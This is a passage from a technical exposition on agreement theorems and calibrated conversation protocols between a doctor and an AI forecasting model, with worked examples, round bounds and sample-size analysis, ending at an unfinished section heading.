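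Shi and colleagues construct a case where only the first report carries information. Three coin flips determine which of two actions is more likely to be right. Alice sees flips 1 and 3, and Bob sees flip 2. Alice's first report reveals flip 1. Flip 2 makes Bob more or less confident in the action Alice named, but never enough to change it, so he names the same action and Alice learns nothing about flip 2. Both keep naming that action forever. With the weights in the paper's example, all three flips together would favour the other action a quarter of the time.

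### The nine states again, with actions

Suppose the true state is 1 and the model speaks first.

1. The model's forecast is 1/3, and it reports "abstain". It would abstain in any of its three cells, so this report rules out nothing. When the parties reported probabilities, the first report ruled out states 7, 8 and 9.
2. The doctor's forecast is 1/2, and the doctor reports "bet". With the cells {5,6,7,8} or {9} the doctor would have abstained, so the report rules out states 5 to 9. The model had already excluded them and stays at 1/3.
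3. The model reports "abstain" again. In state 4, it would have used the doctor's bet to narrow {4,5,6} down to {4}, and it would now have bet. This rules out state 4, and the doctor's forecast falls to 1/3.
4. The doctor reports "abstain". The doctor would do so in any of the three remaining states, so this rules out nothing. Both choices are now common knowledge.

Only the reports in rounds 2 and 3 carry information. The model sends the same message in rounds 1 and 3, but the second time it has heard the doctor bet and still abstains, which is what tells the doctor something. In other states the conversation is shorter:

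| True state | Reports, starting with the model |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | abstain, bet, abstain, abstain |
| 4 | abstain, bet, bet |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 | abstain, abstain |

These conversations last until both parties name the same action, but ε-agreement can end them sooner, sometimes too soon. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the true state is 4. After the doctor bets in round 2, the doctor would lose 0.1 by abstaining, and the model, whose forecast is 1/3, would lose about 0.07 by betting. Neither loss exceeds ε, so the conversation ends and the protocol returns the model's latest report, "abstain", which is worth 0.4. But the model made that forecast before it heard the doctor's bet. It now knows that the patient is ill and that betting is worth 1, so one more round would have corrected the decision. In the other eight states, stopping after round 2 does no harm, because the parties would also abstain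 if they pooled their evidence.

### From equal forecasts to equal actions

Cave in 1983 and Bacharach in 1985 independently extended Aumann's theorem from forecasts to decisions of any kind. Their extension uses the sure-thing principle, which Leonard Savage introduced in 1954 with a story about a businessman. *The impossibility of agreeing to disagree* (Samet, 2022) quotes the story. The businessman is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, and he would also buy it if he knew the Republican would win, so he concludes that he should buy it even though he doesn't know who will win.

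The theorem has five premises.

1. Each party's evidence tells it which cell of its partition contains the true state.
2. A decision rule assigns an action to every set of states, namely the action to take if all one knows is that the true state is in that set. Each party takes the action that its rule assigns to its cell.
3. Both parties have the same rule. Bacharach called such parties like-minded.
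4. The rule obeys the sure-thing principle. If it assigns the same action to several sets that don't overlap, it also assigns that action to their union.
5. Both parties' actions are common knowledge.

It follows that the actions are the same. The set C from Aumann's proof consists of whole cells of A's partition and also of whole cells of B's. Party A takes the same action x throughout C, because its action is common knowledge. The rule therefore assigns x to each of A's cells in C, and by the sure-thing principle it assigns x to C. Likewise, if B's action is y, the rule assigns y to C. A rule assigns only one action to each set, so x = y.

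None of the premises involves probabilities. Like-mindedness replaces the common prior in Aumann's theorem, and the sure-thing principle replaces the step that added up the probabilities. But according to Tarbush (2016) in *Counterfactuals in "agreeing to disagree" type results*, Cave noted that parties satisfy the premises if they have a common prior and a common utility function and choose the best action. The expected utility of an action over a union of separate sets is a weighted average of its expected utilities over those sets. An action that is best on each set is therefore best on the union, provided that the rule always breaks ties in the same way. A doctor and a model with different priors or utilities may not satisfy premise 3, and then the theorem doesn't apply.

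The condition that the sets don't overlap matters. In the betting example, the probability of illness is 1/2 given {1,3} and 1/2 given {2,3}, so the rule assigns "bet" to both. Given their union {1,2,3}, the probability is only 1/3, so the rule assigns "abstain". The probability is lower because state 3 is in both of the smaller sets but counts only once in the union.

Doctors may well break the sure-thing principle. Suppose one drug works equally well against two viruses. A doctor who knows which virus the patient has prescribes the drug at once, but a doctor who doesn't know orders a test first, although the result can't change the treatment. Suppose two doctors with this habit see the same patient, and only one of them knows which virus it is. That doctor prescribes the drug and the other orders a test, and their actions can be common knowledge between them even though they follow the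 same rule.

### States of information that nobody could be in

In 1990, Moses and Nachum objected that the proof applies the rule to states of information that the parties could never be in. It relies on what A would do if it knew only that the true state is in C. But A always knows which cell of its own partition contains the true state, so it can't know only that unless C is a single cell of A's partition. Like-mindedness causes a similar problem because it requires A's rule to cover B's cells, most of which aren't cells of A's partition.

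Tarbush gives the example of someone who always knows whether it is very sunny or raining heavily and takes an umbrella in both cases. According to the sure-thing principle, this person would also take an umbrella if they didn't know which it was. The model contains no state in which the person doesn't know, so it can't represent this claim.

Samet (2010) shows in *Agreeing to disagree* that, in a partition model, what a person knows in one state can't be only part of what they know in another. Suppose the person knows a fact in one state but not in a second. People in these models always know what they don't know, so in the second state the person knows that they don't know the fact. They can't know this in the first state, because it isn't true there. Each state therefore includes some knowledge that the other lacks.

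The objection matters little in the most important case here, where A and B maximise the same expected utility under the same prior, because the proof then needs no hypothetical choices. In each of A's cells within C, x is at least as good as y, so x is at least as good as y on average over C. In each of B's cells, y is at least as good as x, so the reverse also holds over C. Both can be true only if x and y tie in every cell, so A and B would have chosen the same action if they break ties in the same way. The objection is more serious for rules that don't come from probabilities, such as a clinical guideline that covers only the situations doctors actually meet.

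### Repairing the theorem

Samet's 2010 repair compares two people in one state instead of one person in two states. If Bob knows that Alice knows everything he knows, and he knows her decision, he makes the same decision. Samet illustrates this with two detectives who trained at the same academy. They gather evidence together until Bob goes home, and Alice keeps working. Bob knows that he would have decided as Alice did if he had seen all her evidence, so he adopts her decision.

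This principle alone doesn't cover a doctor and a model who each know something the other doesn't. Samet therefore also requires that the principle can still be satisfied after adding a third detective, E.P. Dummy, who never knows anything that the others don't. We can let Dummy know exactly what is common knowledge between Alice and Bob. If their decisions are common knowledge, Dummy knows both decisions and knows that Alice and Bob are at least as well informed. Dummy must then copy both, so Alice and Bob have made the same decision. Dummy's cell is the set C, so C is now something a person could know. Tarbush calls the solution ingenious but points out that, unlike Savage's principle, Samet's has no straightforward version for one person.

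Aumann and Hart (2006), in *Agreeing on Decisions*, reformulate the theorem to avoid the flaw and make clear when the theorem applies. They describe information with sentences in a formal language. As Tarbush explains, they require that decisions depend only on what people know about basic facts, such as whether it is raining, and not on what they know about each other's knowledge. This excludes, for example, a client who pays an analyst for advice only if the client knows that the analyst is better informed. A doctor's choice of treatment seems to satisfy the condition, since its value depends on the patient and not on the information the model has.

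Tarbush's own solution adds imaginary states to the model. In each of them, one party is secretly more ignorant, and everyone else's information stays the same. In the umbrella example, the person in the added states can't tell sun from rain. The sure-thing principle then refers only to beliefs that somebody in the model has. The drawback is that people in the imaginary states may have false beliefs and may not know what they don't know.

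In the 2022 paper, Samet finds a condition that is equivalent to the theorem's conclusion and uses only choices that people could really face. Suppose Adam's decision is the same under each of several bodies of knowledge, and Eve's decision is the same under each of several of her own. The condition requires their decisions to match if what Adam's bodies of knowledge have in common is the same as what Eve's have in common. The idea is that whatever varies without changing a decision is irrelevant to it. But because the condition is equivalent to the conclusion, it is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks that like-minded people can agree to disagree.

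### When three or more parties report in turn

So far, both parties have heard every report. Parikh and Krasucki (1990) studied groups in which each report reaches only one other member, for instance from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. *Consensus, Communication and Knowledge* (Ménager, 2005) recounts their proof that the members come to report the same value if the rule is convex. A rule is convex if its value for a union of two non-overlapping sets is a weighted average of its values for the two sets. Forecasts from a common prior meet this condition. Actions can't be averaged, and Parikh and Krasucki showed that the sure-thing principle alone may not be enough for agreement.

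Here is a simple case of such a failure. Three specialists treat one patient, for whom there are a scan, a blood test and a biopsy, each with a high or a low result. Each result has its own drug, and the dose depends on whether the result is high or low. All three specialists follow the same rule, which tells them which result to treat by:

| Specialist | Knows | Treats by | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
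| Ana | scan and biopsy | scan | Ben |
| Ben | scan and blood test | blood test | Cem |
| Cem | blood test and biopsy | biopsy | Ana |

Someone who knew only one result would choose a treatment based on that result, and the rule assigns a different treatment to every other possible state of knowledge, so it obeys the sure-thing principle. But each listener already knows the result behind the report they receive, so nobody learns anything, and the three keep recommending different drugs forever. If they met in one room, they would soon all know all three results and choose the same treatment.

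Krasucki proved in 1996 that the sure-thing principle is enough if the lines of communication contain no cycle. For example, suppose Ben talks with both Ana and Cem, but Ana and Cem don't talk to each other. The argument for two parties then applies to each pair that talks.

Ménager proved that the cycle does no harm either if the members are Bayesians who maximise expected utility. One way to see this, for members who share a prior and a utility function, starts at the point where reports no longer carry information. Each listener then knows the speaker's action and could copy it, so the listener's own choice must be at least as good on average. Average utility therefore can't fall from speaker to listener, and because the circle returns to the first member, it must be the same for everyone. Each listener is then indifferent between their own action and the one they hear, so a shared way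 of breaking ties makes the actions equal. The specialists can't be maximising any shared expected utility, because Ben would have to do better than Ana, Cem better than Ben, and Ana better than Cem.

Even when private reports lead a group to agree, the agreement may not be common knowledge. *Common Knowledge and Consensus with Noisy Communication* shows that if messages are private and noisy, nothing can become common knowledge unless it already was at the start, although the group may still reach a consensus. *Efficient communication, common knowledge, and consensus* offers a remedy for groups whose members talk in pairs, in which each member passes on their own report and the latest report they know of from everyone else. Ben would then tell Cem about Ana's report as well as his own, and Cem would know all three results.

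## Calibration in place of a shared prior

The agreement results so far assume that the parties share a prior or a decision rule and apply it without error. In *Collaborative Prediction via Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Goel (2025) says Aumann's theorem rests on implausible assumptions about what the parties know and can compute. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina and colleagues replace these assumptions with a condition on each party's track record. A party can arrive at its forecasts in any way, as long as they match the outcomes over many cases. They must do so separately for the cases where the other party had just reported 30%, those where it had just reported 80%, and so on.

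### Calibrated overall but not in conversation

Suppose the model first forecasts a 0.3 probability of illness for 40 patients and 0.8 for another 60. The doctor answers 0.6 for all 100, and 60 of them turn out to be ill.

| Model's last forecast | Patients | Doctor's forecast | Ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40 | 0.6 | 18 | 45% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 0.6 | 42 | 70% |
| Either | 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 60% |

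The doctor is perfectly calibrated by the ordinary standard but isn't conversation-calibrated, because the doctor's 0.6 is too high when the model has just reported 0.3 and too low when it has just reported 0.8. A doctor who answered 0.45 to the model's 0.3 and 0.7 to its 0.8 would be conversation-calibrated without copying the model, whose own forecasts are wrong in both groups. Conversation calibration means learning from experience how strongly the other party's messages predict the outcome, which may be more or less strongly than the messages themselves suggest.

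### The exact condition

The cases in the table are easy to group because each party uses only one or two numbers. Real forecasts might never repeat, and then every group would contain a single case. Collina and colleagues therefore sort the other party's last forecast into buckets, intervals of equal width such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2.

A party's own forecasts raise a similar difficulty, because a tiny change in them can greatly change the usual calibration error. Suppose 50 of 100 patients are ill and a forecaster reports 0.5 for everyone, so the error is 0. If the forecasts change to 0.501 for the patients who turn out to be ill and 0.499 for the rest, the error jumps to 49.9, because everyone at 0.501 is ill and everyone at 0.499 is healthy. In *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022), Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues proposed a measure without such jumps, the distance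 to calibration, which is the smallest total change that would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated. In this example it is at most 0.1, since moving each of the 100 forecasts by 0.001 makes them all 0.5 again. A small change in the forecasts changes this distance by at most the same amount (*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, 2025).

The distance is also never larger than the usual calibration error, because replacing each forecast with the share of ill patients among those who received it produces calibrated forecasts. The doctor in the table has a distance of 0 over all 100 patients but 6 in each group. Calibrated forecasts must add up to the number of ill patients, and the doctor's add up to 24 in the group where 18 were ill and to 36 in the group where 42 were ill.

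The condition has two settings, a bucket width g and an error function f, which gives the distance allowed for a group of any size. For each round k in which the party speaks and each bucket i, let S be the set of cases that reach round k and in which the other party's forecast in round k − 1 fell in bucket i. The party is conversation-calibrated if, for every such k and i, the distance to calibration of its round-k forecasts over S is at most f(|S|), where |S| is the number of cases in S. The theorem is useful only if f(|S|) grows more slowly than |S|, for example like its square root.

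A party's forecasts need to be right on average given its own current forecast and the other's last one, but not given the whole conversation. This keeps the number of groups small. With ten buckets, there are ten possible last messages but a million possible sequences of six messages. But the condition must hold separately for the cases that reach each round, and only cases where the parties disagree reach round 3. A doctor who is calibrated over all patients may be poorly calibrated on those cases.

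The model's opening forecast has no earlier message to be judged against, and the theorem below doesn't require it to be calibrated. Shi and colleagues use a slightly stricter version without buckets, in which the opening forecast must also be calibrated.

### Why disagreement can't last

The main theorem concerns a long series of T cases. If both parties are conversation-calibrated, they come within ε of each other in all but a share δ of the cases after at most

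1/(ε²δ − β(T))

rounds. The term β(T) covers the width of the buckets and the remaining calibration error, and it shrinks as T grows. Once it is at most half of ε²δ, the bound is 2/(ε²δ).

The idea of the proof is easiest to see if both parties are perfectly conversation-calibrated and the buckets are so narrow that we can ignore their width. Take all the cases in which the previous speaker reported w and the new speaker reports v. Because the new speaker is conversation-calibrated, the share of ill patients in this group is exactly v. If a share v of N patients is ill, a forecast of x for all of them has a total squared error of

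N·v(1 − v) + N·(x − v)².

The last term is zero for the new speaker, whose forecast is v, and N·(w − v)² for the previous speaker. The new speaker's squared error is therefore lower by the squared gap between the two forecasts, summed over the cases.

A case continues only if this gap is at least ε, so each continuing case lowers the total squared error by at least ε². Cases that end in this round don't raise the total, and cases that ended earlier keep their final forecasts. If more than δT cases continue, the total therefore falls by more than ε²δT. It starts at no more than T and can't fall below zero, so fewer than 1/(ε²δ) rounds can have more than δT continuing cases.

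The two doctors from the table show why ordinary calibration isn't enough. The model's total squared error over the 100 patients is 24. The doctor who always answers 0.6 differs from the model by 0.3 or 0.2 on every patient but also has a squared error of 24, so the disagreement doesn't reduce the error. The doctor who answers 0.45 or 0.7 differs from the model by only 0.15 or 0.1 but has an error of 22.5. The reduction of 1.5 equals 40 × 0.15² + 60 × 0.1², as the proof requires.

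Aaronson's proof for Bayesians uses the same identity, but with averages under the shared prior instead of sums over actual cases. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the bound of Collina and colleagues is 2,000 rounds, twice Aaronson's. The doctor sends half of the messages and, at the pace of the Dutch oncologists, would need five to seven hours for a single patient.

Few conversations should come near this limit, because it assumes that the parties start with the largest possible error, which means being certain and wrong about every patient. If the average squared error starts at 0.24, as in the table, the same proof gives a limit of 480 rounds. That is still a lot of rounds for one patient, and the theorem doesn't give the length of a typical conversation.

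The proof also shows that talking improves accuracy. As long as a share δ of the cases is still open, each round lowers the average squared error by about ε²δ, or 0.001 in the example. (The paper's introduction instead gives an improvement that grows with 1/(δε²), which can't be right because the error is never above 1.) The improvement is measured against the model's forecast in round 1 and the human's in round 2. By round 2 the human has already seen the model's forecast, so the theorem doesn't show that the pair does better than the human would alone.

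### Making a fixed model conversation-calibrated

Any existing model can be made to meet the condition without retraining. *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T+1 Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes the simple predictor this builds on, which stays nearly calibrated whatever the outcomes are.

The predictor uses a grid of values, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. For each value it keeps a balance, which is the sum of the forecasts credited to that value minus the number of ill patients among those cases. Before each case it finds two neighbouring values, the lower with a balance of zero or less and the upper with a balance of zero or more. Such a pair always exists because the balance at 0 can never be positive and the balance at 1 can never be negative. The predictor reports either value. When it learns the outcome, it credits the case to the upper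 value if the patient was ill and to the lower value if not, regardless of which one it reported.

For example, suppose the balance is −0.2 at 0.6 and 0.4 at 0.7, and the predictor reports 0.6. If the patient is ill, the case counts towards the balance at 0.7, which falls to 0.4 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.1. If the patient is healthy, the case counts towards the balance at 0.6, which rises to −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4. Each case pushes a balance towards zero, so the balance can overshoot but never ends up more than 1 away from zero.

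A grid with m steps has m + 1 values, and the credited forecasts have a calibration error of at most m + 1. The reported forecasts differ from the credited ones by at most 1/m per case. Over T cases, the distance to calibration is therefore at most T/m + m + 1, and setting m to √T gives 2√T + 1. For 10,000 cases that is 201, or about 0.02 per case. If T isn't known in advance, the predictor can restart with a finer grid each time the number of cases doubles.

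Collina and colleagues use many copies of this predictor in an algorithm called Converse, which handles each case as follows.

1. In round 1, Converse sends the existing model's forecast unchanged.
2. In each later round of its own, it reads the human's last forecast. If that is within ε of its own last forecast, the conversation ends.
3. Otherwise it finds the bucket that contains the human's forecast and turns to the predictor reserved for this round and this bucket, starting a new one if necessary.
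4. It sends that predictor's forecast.
5. When the outcome becomes known, it passes it to every predictor that it used in this case.

Each predictor handles exactly one of the groups in the definition, so the model is conversation-calibrated if every predictor is calibrated on its own cases. The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the original model is, how the human behaves or how the cases arise.

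The drawback is that these predictors use only past outcomes, so from round 3 onwards the model's messages no longer depend directly on the scan or the laboratory values. If the doctor has just reported 0.6, Converse returns roughly the share of past patients who were ill when the doctor gave a similar number at that stage. Two patients with very different scans would then get about the same answer. The scan affects the conversation only through the opening forecast and the doctor's reaction to it.

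*Collaborative Prediction*, by Collina and colleagues, introduces a stronger condition, no conversation swap regret, that takes the parties' features into account. Within each group defined by a party's own forecast and the other's last one, the party must do at least as well as the best rule in a chosen class of rules based on its own features. If that class includes constant forecasts, the party is also conversation-calibrated, so the theorem on fast agreement still applies.

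### How many cases it takes

If both parties use Converse and we take the error function to be a plain square root, the best bucket width is 1/T^(1/3). Narrower buckets would describe the other party's message more precisely but leave fewer cases in each bucket. With this width, β(T) is 12/T^(1/3), and it is at most half of ε²δ once T reaches

(24/(ε²δ))³.

The number of cases is thus of order 1/(ε⁶δ³). If ε and δ are both 0.1, this is a billion without the constant and about 14 trillion with it. A doctor who sees 6,000 patients a year would need more than 160,000 years to reach even a billion. After a million cases, β(T) is still 0.12. The theorem guarantees nothing unless ε²δ is larger than that, which would require tolerances of around 0.5.

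The exponent depends on how quickly calibration error can shrink, which is the reason for using distance to calibration. In the table below, n is the number of cases a predictor has handled.

| Calibration error after n cases | Cases that suffice, up to constants | If ε = δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| n^(2/3), long achievable for the usual calibration error | 1/(ε²δ)⁴ | 10¹² |
| n^(1/2), achieved for distance to calibration | 1/(ε²δ)³ | 10⁹ |
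| n^(1/3), the lowest distance not yet ruled out | 1/(ε²δ)^2.5 | 3 × 10⁷ |

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues report that no algorithm can guarantee an error below about n^0.54 on the usual measure of calibration, so an error of order √n cannot be guaranteed on that measure. For distance to calibration, Qiao and Zheng proved in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (2024) that an adversary who chooses the outcomes can always force an error of order n^(1/3). Even a predictor that matched this limit would need tens of millions of cases here.

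All of these figures hold for the worst possible sequence of outcomes, but no adversary chooses a hospital's patients. Qiao and Zheng show that if the outcomes are known to be independent coin flips, a forecaster can keep the distance down to a power of the logarithm of n. A hospital with ordinary patients probably needs far fewer cases than the theorem requires, but we can't work out how many from the theorem.

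### Several numbers at once

When the parties exchange vectors of d numbers, they agree once their values for every entry are within ε of each other. Conversation calibration applies to each entry separately, in groups defined by the other party's last forecast for that entry. With ten entries and ten buckets per entry, this makes 100 groups per round, whereas grouping by the whole vector would make ten billion.

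The bound on the number of rounds becomes 2d/(ε²δ), or 20,000 for ten entries in the running example. The factor d appears because the squared error summed over the entries can now reach d per case. The number of cases needed grows by a factor of d³.

This bound is higher than necessary for a list of diagnoses of which exactly one is correct. If the probabilities add up to 1, the summed squared error of a forecast is at most 2, however long the list. The same proof then gives a bound of 4/(ε²δ) rounds, or 4,000. The factor d is needed only when the entries can all be badly wrong at once, as with forecasts of ten separate complications.

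### Why a Bayesian meets the condition

Suppose cases are drawn independently from a prior that the doctor knows to be correct, and the doctor also knows how the model produces its messages. The doctor's forecasts then already take the model's last message into account. So if we take the cases where the doctor reports 0.7 and group them by that message, about 70% of the patients in each group should be ill.

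Collina and colleagues make this precise by imagining that, just after the doctor's report, the patient's true state is discarded and redrawn, with the doctor's forecast as the probability of illness. Redrawing doesn't change the probability of any possible record of the conversation and outcome, but each patient is now ill with exactly the reported probability. In any group of n cases, the sum of the forecasts and the number of ill patients will then differ only by chance, by something like √n, even if the model performs poorly.

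A Bayesian may never report the same number twice. The usual calibration error would then compare each forecast with a single outcome and stay large no matter how many forecasts there were. The distance to calibration doesn't have this problem, because moving all the forecasts in a narrow range to one common value adds little to the distance. Collina and colleagues show that a Bayesian's distance to calibration is at most of order n^(3/4), which is small compared with n when n is large.

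But a person can be conversation-calibrated without being anything like a Bayesian. For example, a doctor who skips the examination and answers 0.45 whenever the model reports 0.3 can be perfectly conversation-calibrated.

### From many cases to one conversation

The theorem limits the share of long conversations in a series, whereas Aaronson's result gives a probability for a single conversation. For two Bayesians with the same correct prior, a guarantee about the series implies one about the single conversation.

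The patient can be treated as the first in an endless series of independent draws from a prior that the human and the model both know. Both are conversation-calibrated over the series, so all but a small share of their conversations are short. Because they already know the prior, they learn nothing about later patients from earlier ones, and each conversation has the same chance of being long. That chance equals the long-run share of long conversations, which is small. The first conversation would go the same way without the others, so its chance of being long is just as small when there is only one patient.

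The resulting bound is 3d/(ε²δ) rounds with probability at least 1 − δ, or 3,000 rounds for a single number in the running example. The factor of 3 arises because two thirds of δ covers the possibility that either party's calibration fails by chance. Such a failure becomes very unlikely in a long enough series, so the factor could probably be reduced to nearly 1, which would match Aaronson's bound.

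A doctor and a model that are only conversation-calibrated have no such guarantee about an individual patient. If δ is 0.1, the theorem allows one conversation in ten to run long, and these could all be about patients with the same rare disease.

### More than two parties

The method extends to n parties who speak in turn and all hear each other. One of them, party 1, must be conversation-calibrated with respect to each of the others, and the others only with respect to party 1. The conversation ends when everyone is within ε/2 of party 1, since any two parties are then within ε of each other. Party 1 can be the model, so that each person only has to be calibrated with respect to the model.

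Party 1 only has to be calibrated on what each other party said separately, not on every combination of what they said. With five parties and ten buckets, it faces 40 groups per round instead of 10,000. These groups overlap because each case belongs to one group for every other party, so running a separate predictor for each group no longer works. Collina and colleagues instead use an algorithm by Noarov and others that keeps forecasts unbiased on many overlapping groups at once.

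The length of the conversation is less clear. The paper's introduction gives a bound of 2n/(ε²δ) messages, but the theorem in its appendix gives at least 4n/(ε²δ), since the parties must come within ε/2 and the proof uses the square of that distance. Even this looks too low. In the proof, party 1's average squared error falls by about ε²δ/(4n) with each full circuit of the group, but the bound is calculated as if it fell by that much with every message. Counting the gain once per circuit gives 4n²/(ε²δ), which for five parties in the running example is 100,000 messages instead of the introduction's 10,000. The number of messages each party sends would then grow with n, although the paper states that it doesn't depend on n. A sufficient number of cases is of order n⁶/(ε¹²δ⁶), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is more than 10²² for the same five parties.

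### What the condition asks of a clinic

The predictors in Converse learn only from outcomes, so their forecasts depend on which outcomes are recorded. Suppose the model gives 100 patients a 10% chance of illness, 10 of them are ill, and the doctor sends them all home. If the hospital records outcomes only for the 20 who return, and 8 of those are ill, a predictor that learns from these records will move its forecast towards 40%, even though 10% was right. Leaving out the patients who don't return doesn't help if ill patients are more likely to return.

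In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina and colleagues give a version that needs outcomes only during training. It assumes that old and new cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Both parties fit their forecasting rules to past cases with known outcomes, then discuss new cases without waiting for the results. This would suit two models better than a doctor and a model, because the doctor would have to answer the model's messages about every training case.

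Cases must also recur, but only in the sense that enough conversations must reach the same round with the other party's last forecast in the same bucket. The patients needn't resemble each other, and the patient population may even change over time. But calibration over a whole record can hide such a change. Suppose a forecaster reports 0.5 for 100 patients, of whom the first 50 are all healthy and the last 50 all ill. The record is perfectly calibrated, but 0.5 would be a poor forecast for the next patient.

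The most demanding premise is that the human must also meet the condition. Suppose 40% of patients are ill and the doctor reports 0.9 for every one of them. The model soon learns to answer 0.4, but the doctor keeps saying 0.9. The average squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.24 with each of the model's messages and returns to 0.49 with each of the doctor's, and the two never agree. Experiments are needed to find out whether actual people do better. Checking a particular doctor would take a while, because the patients have to be divided into many groups. Ten buckets for the model's last forecast and ten for the doctor's own make 100 groups in round 2. With 6,000 patients a year, each group would average 60, so the share of ill patients in a group could easily be off by six percentage points by chance.

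The doctor could in principle run Converse too, and Collina and colleagues state one result for two parties who both run it. But Converse would replace the doctor's replies with frequencies from past cases, which would lose whatever the doctor noticed about this patient.

Shi and colleagues suggest a correction that keeps it. They consider a speaker whose reports are too confident or too timid and also lean towards whatever the other party has just said. For a speaker who should report p after hearing q, they write the distorted report as

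½ + c(p − ½) + λ(q − ½),

where c sets the confidence and λ the pull of the other's message. Suppose c and λ are both 0.5, the model has just reported 0.4, and the doctor's evidence supports 0.7. The doctor then reports 0.55. A separate predictor, trained on past outcomes to forecast illness from the last two messages, can learn that 0.55 after 0.4 really means 0.7. Shi and colleagues prove this for their example with coin flips, where the corrected messages are conversation-calibrated and lose none of the speaker's information. The correction works for other distortions too, as long as different beliefs lead to different reports after the same message. It can't help with a doctor who says "fifty-fifty" whenever the case is unclear.

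## How reports of chosen actions lead to agreement

A doctor who calls every unclear case "fifty-fifty" still has to decide whether to treat the patient, and can report that decision instead of a probability. Collina and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for parties who exchange only their chosen actions. Every disagreement raises the utility of the actions they report, just as every disagreement lowered the squared error of their forecasts when they exchanged probabilities. The proof is sound, but it needs a different stopping rule from the one in the paper.

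### What the utility function must satisfy

The theorem assumes a finite list of actions and one utility function, which both parties know. The outcome of a case is a vector y of d numbers between 0 and 1. If exactly one of d diagnoses is correct, y has a 1 for that diagnosis and 0 everywhere else, and a forecast is a vector of probabilities. The value of action a under outcome y, written U(a, y), lies between 0 and 1 and must be linear in y. For example, the utilities of one action in two cases must add up like this:

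U(a, y₁) + U(a, y₂) = U(a, y₁ + y₂).

Anyone who maximises expected utility over a list of outcomes meets this condition, whatever values they put in the table, because an expected utility is a weighted average. Linearity can fail when the entries of y describe separate events. Suppose y records ten possible complications, two of which are mild on their own but fatal together. The value of an action then depends on whether both occur, and no weighted sum of the ten entries can express that. Listing every combination as its own outcome restores linearity, but ten complications have 1,024 combinations.

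The theorem also uses a constant L, chosen so that if the entries of y change by a total of x, the utility of any action changes by at most Lx. For a table with values between 0 and 1, L = 1 is always enough.

The outcome should also be a fact that the chosen action doesn't alter, such as whether the patient had an infection on arrival. The proof compares how well treating and waiting would each have worked for the same patient. If treatment changes the outcome, the hospital can't tell from its records how well waiting would have worked.

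### Decision-conversation calibration

Take a party that speaks in round k, and two actions a and b. Let G be the group of cases that reach round k in which the other party's last report was a and the speaker now reports b. The speaker is decision-conversation-calibrated if, for every such group and every entry of the outcome vector,

|sum of forecasts over G − sum of outcomes over G| ≤ f(n),

where n is the number of cases in G and f is an error function that grows more slowly than n. If f is zero, the forecasts are unbiased in every group. These are the forecasts behind the reports, which the speaker never announces.

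The condition is fairly weak. Suppose the model has reported "treat" for 100 patients and the doctor answers "wait" for all of them, forecasting a 5% chance of illness for 50 patients and 15% for the other 50. If 8 patients in the first group and 2 in the second are ill, the doctor has ranked the two groups the wrong way round. But the forecasts add up to 10 expected cases and 10 patients are ill, so the doctor meets the condition.

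With four actions there are 16 groups per round, however many diagnoses are on the list. Grouping cases by the action a forecast leads to predates these protocols. In *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*, Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023) ask when a decision maker can safely act as if a forecast were correct. Full calibration is enough, but for d-dimensional forecasts it requires a number of groups that grows exponentially with d. They show that the forecasts only need to be unbiased over the cases that lead to each action. The decision maker then has no swap regret, which means that replacing one action with another every time it was chosen would not have improved the results.

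*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) gives another reason for the same choice of groups. Suppose a decision maker knows only that the forecasts are unbiased in this sense and wants to guard against the worst outcomes consistent with that. Then no rule that uses only the forecast, however cautious, does better than taking the best response to it. This remains true if the forecasts also pass further tests.

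### From believed gains to actual gains

Suppose treating is worth 0.7 whether or not the patient is ill, while waiting is worth 1 if the patient is healthy and 0 if ill. Waiting is then the best response whenever the forecast of illness is below 30%. In 100 cases the model reports "treat", and the doctor, who forecasts a 10% chance of illness for each patient, answers "wait". The doctor expects waiting to earn 0.9 per patient, 0.2 more than treating, or 20 more over the 100 cases.

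If 10 of the patients are ill, waiting earns 90 and the model's choice, treating, earns 70, so the doctor gains 20 by waiting. If 50 are ill, waiting earns 50 and treating still earns 70, so the doctor loses 20. The proof assumes unbiased forecasts, which rules out the second case.

A speaker *disputes* a case if, by the speaker's current forecast, accepting the other party's last action would lose more than ε. The proof has five steps.

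1. Sort the cases that reach round k by the pair of actions reported. In one group, the previous speaker reported a and the current speaker reports b. Let P be the sum of the current speaker's forecasts over this group and Y the sum of the outcomes.
2. By linearity, the current speaker expects b to earn U(b, P) − U(a, P) more than a over the whole group, and it actually earns U(b, Y) − U(a, Y) more.
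3. The forecasts are unbiased in this group, so P = Y, and the actual gain equals the believed gain.
4. The believed gain is never negative in any case, because b is the speaker's best response, and it is more than ε in every disputed case. Cases that ended earlier keep their final action and add nothing. Over all groups, the total utility therefore rises by at least ε for every disputed case.
5. The total utility of T cases can't exceed T, so the disputes must run out.

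The table below follows 200 patients through round 2. The second row contains the 100 patients from the example. The doctor gives the same forecast for every patient within a row.

| Model's report | Doctor's answer | Patients | Doctor's forecast | Ill | Utility of the model's action | Utility of the doctor's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | Treat | 60 | 60% | 36 | 42 | 42 |
| Treat | Wait | 100 | 10% | 10 | 70 | 90 |
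| Wait | Treat | 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Wait | Wait | 20 | 5% | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| All | | 200 | | 57 | 141 | 165 |

The doctor disputes the 120 cases in the middle two rows. With ε at 0.1, the total utility must rise by at least 12, and it rises by 24. Suppose that in round 3 the model accepts the doctor's choice for 110 of these patients but insists on treating the other 10, whom the doctor wanted to leave untreated. It forecasts a 60% chance of illness for these 10, and 6 are ill. Treating them yields a utility of 7 instead of 4, which brings the total to 168. The doctor's forecasts were unbiased over the 100 patients in the second row, but the doctor missed a small group that the model could identify.

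### How many rounds it takes

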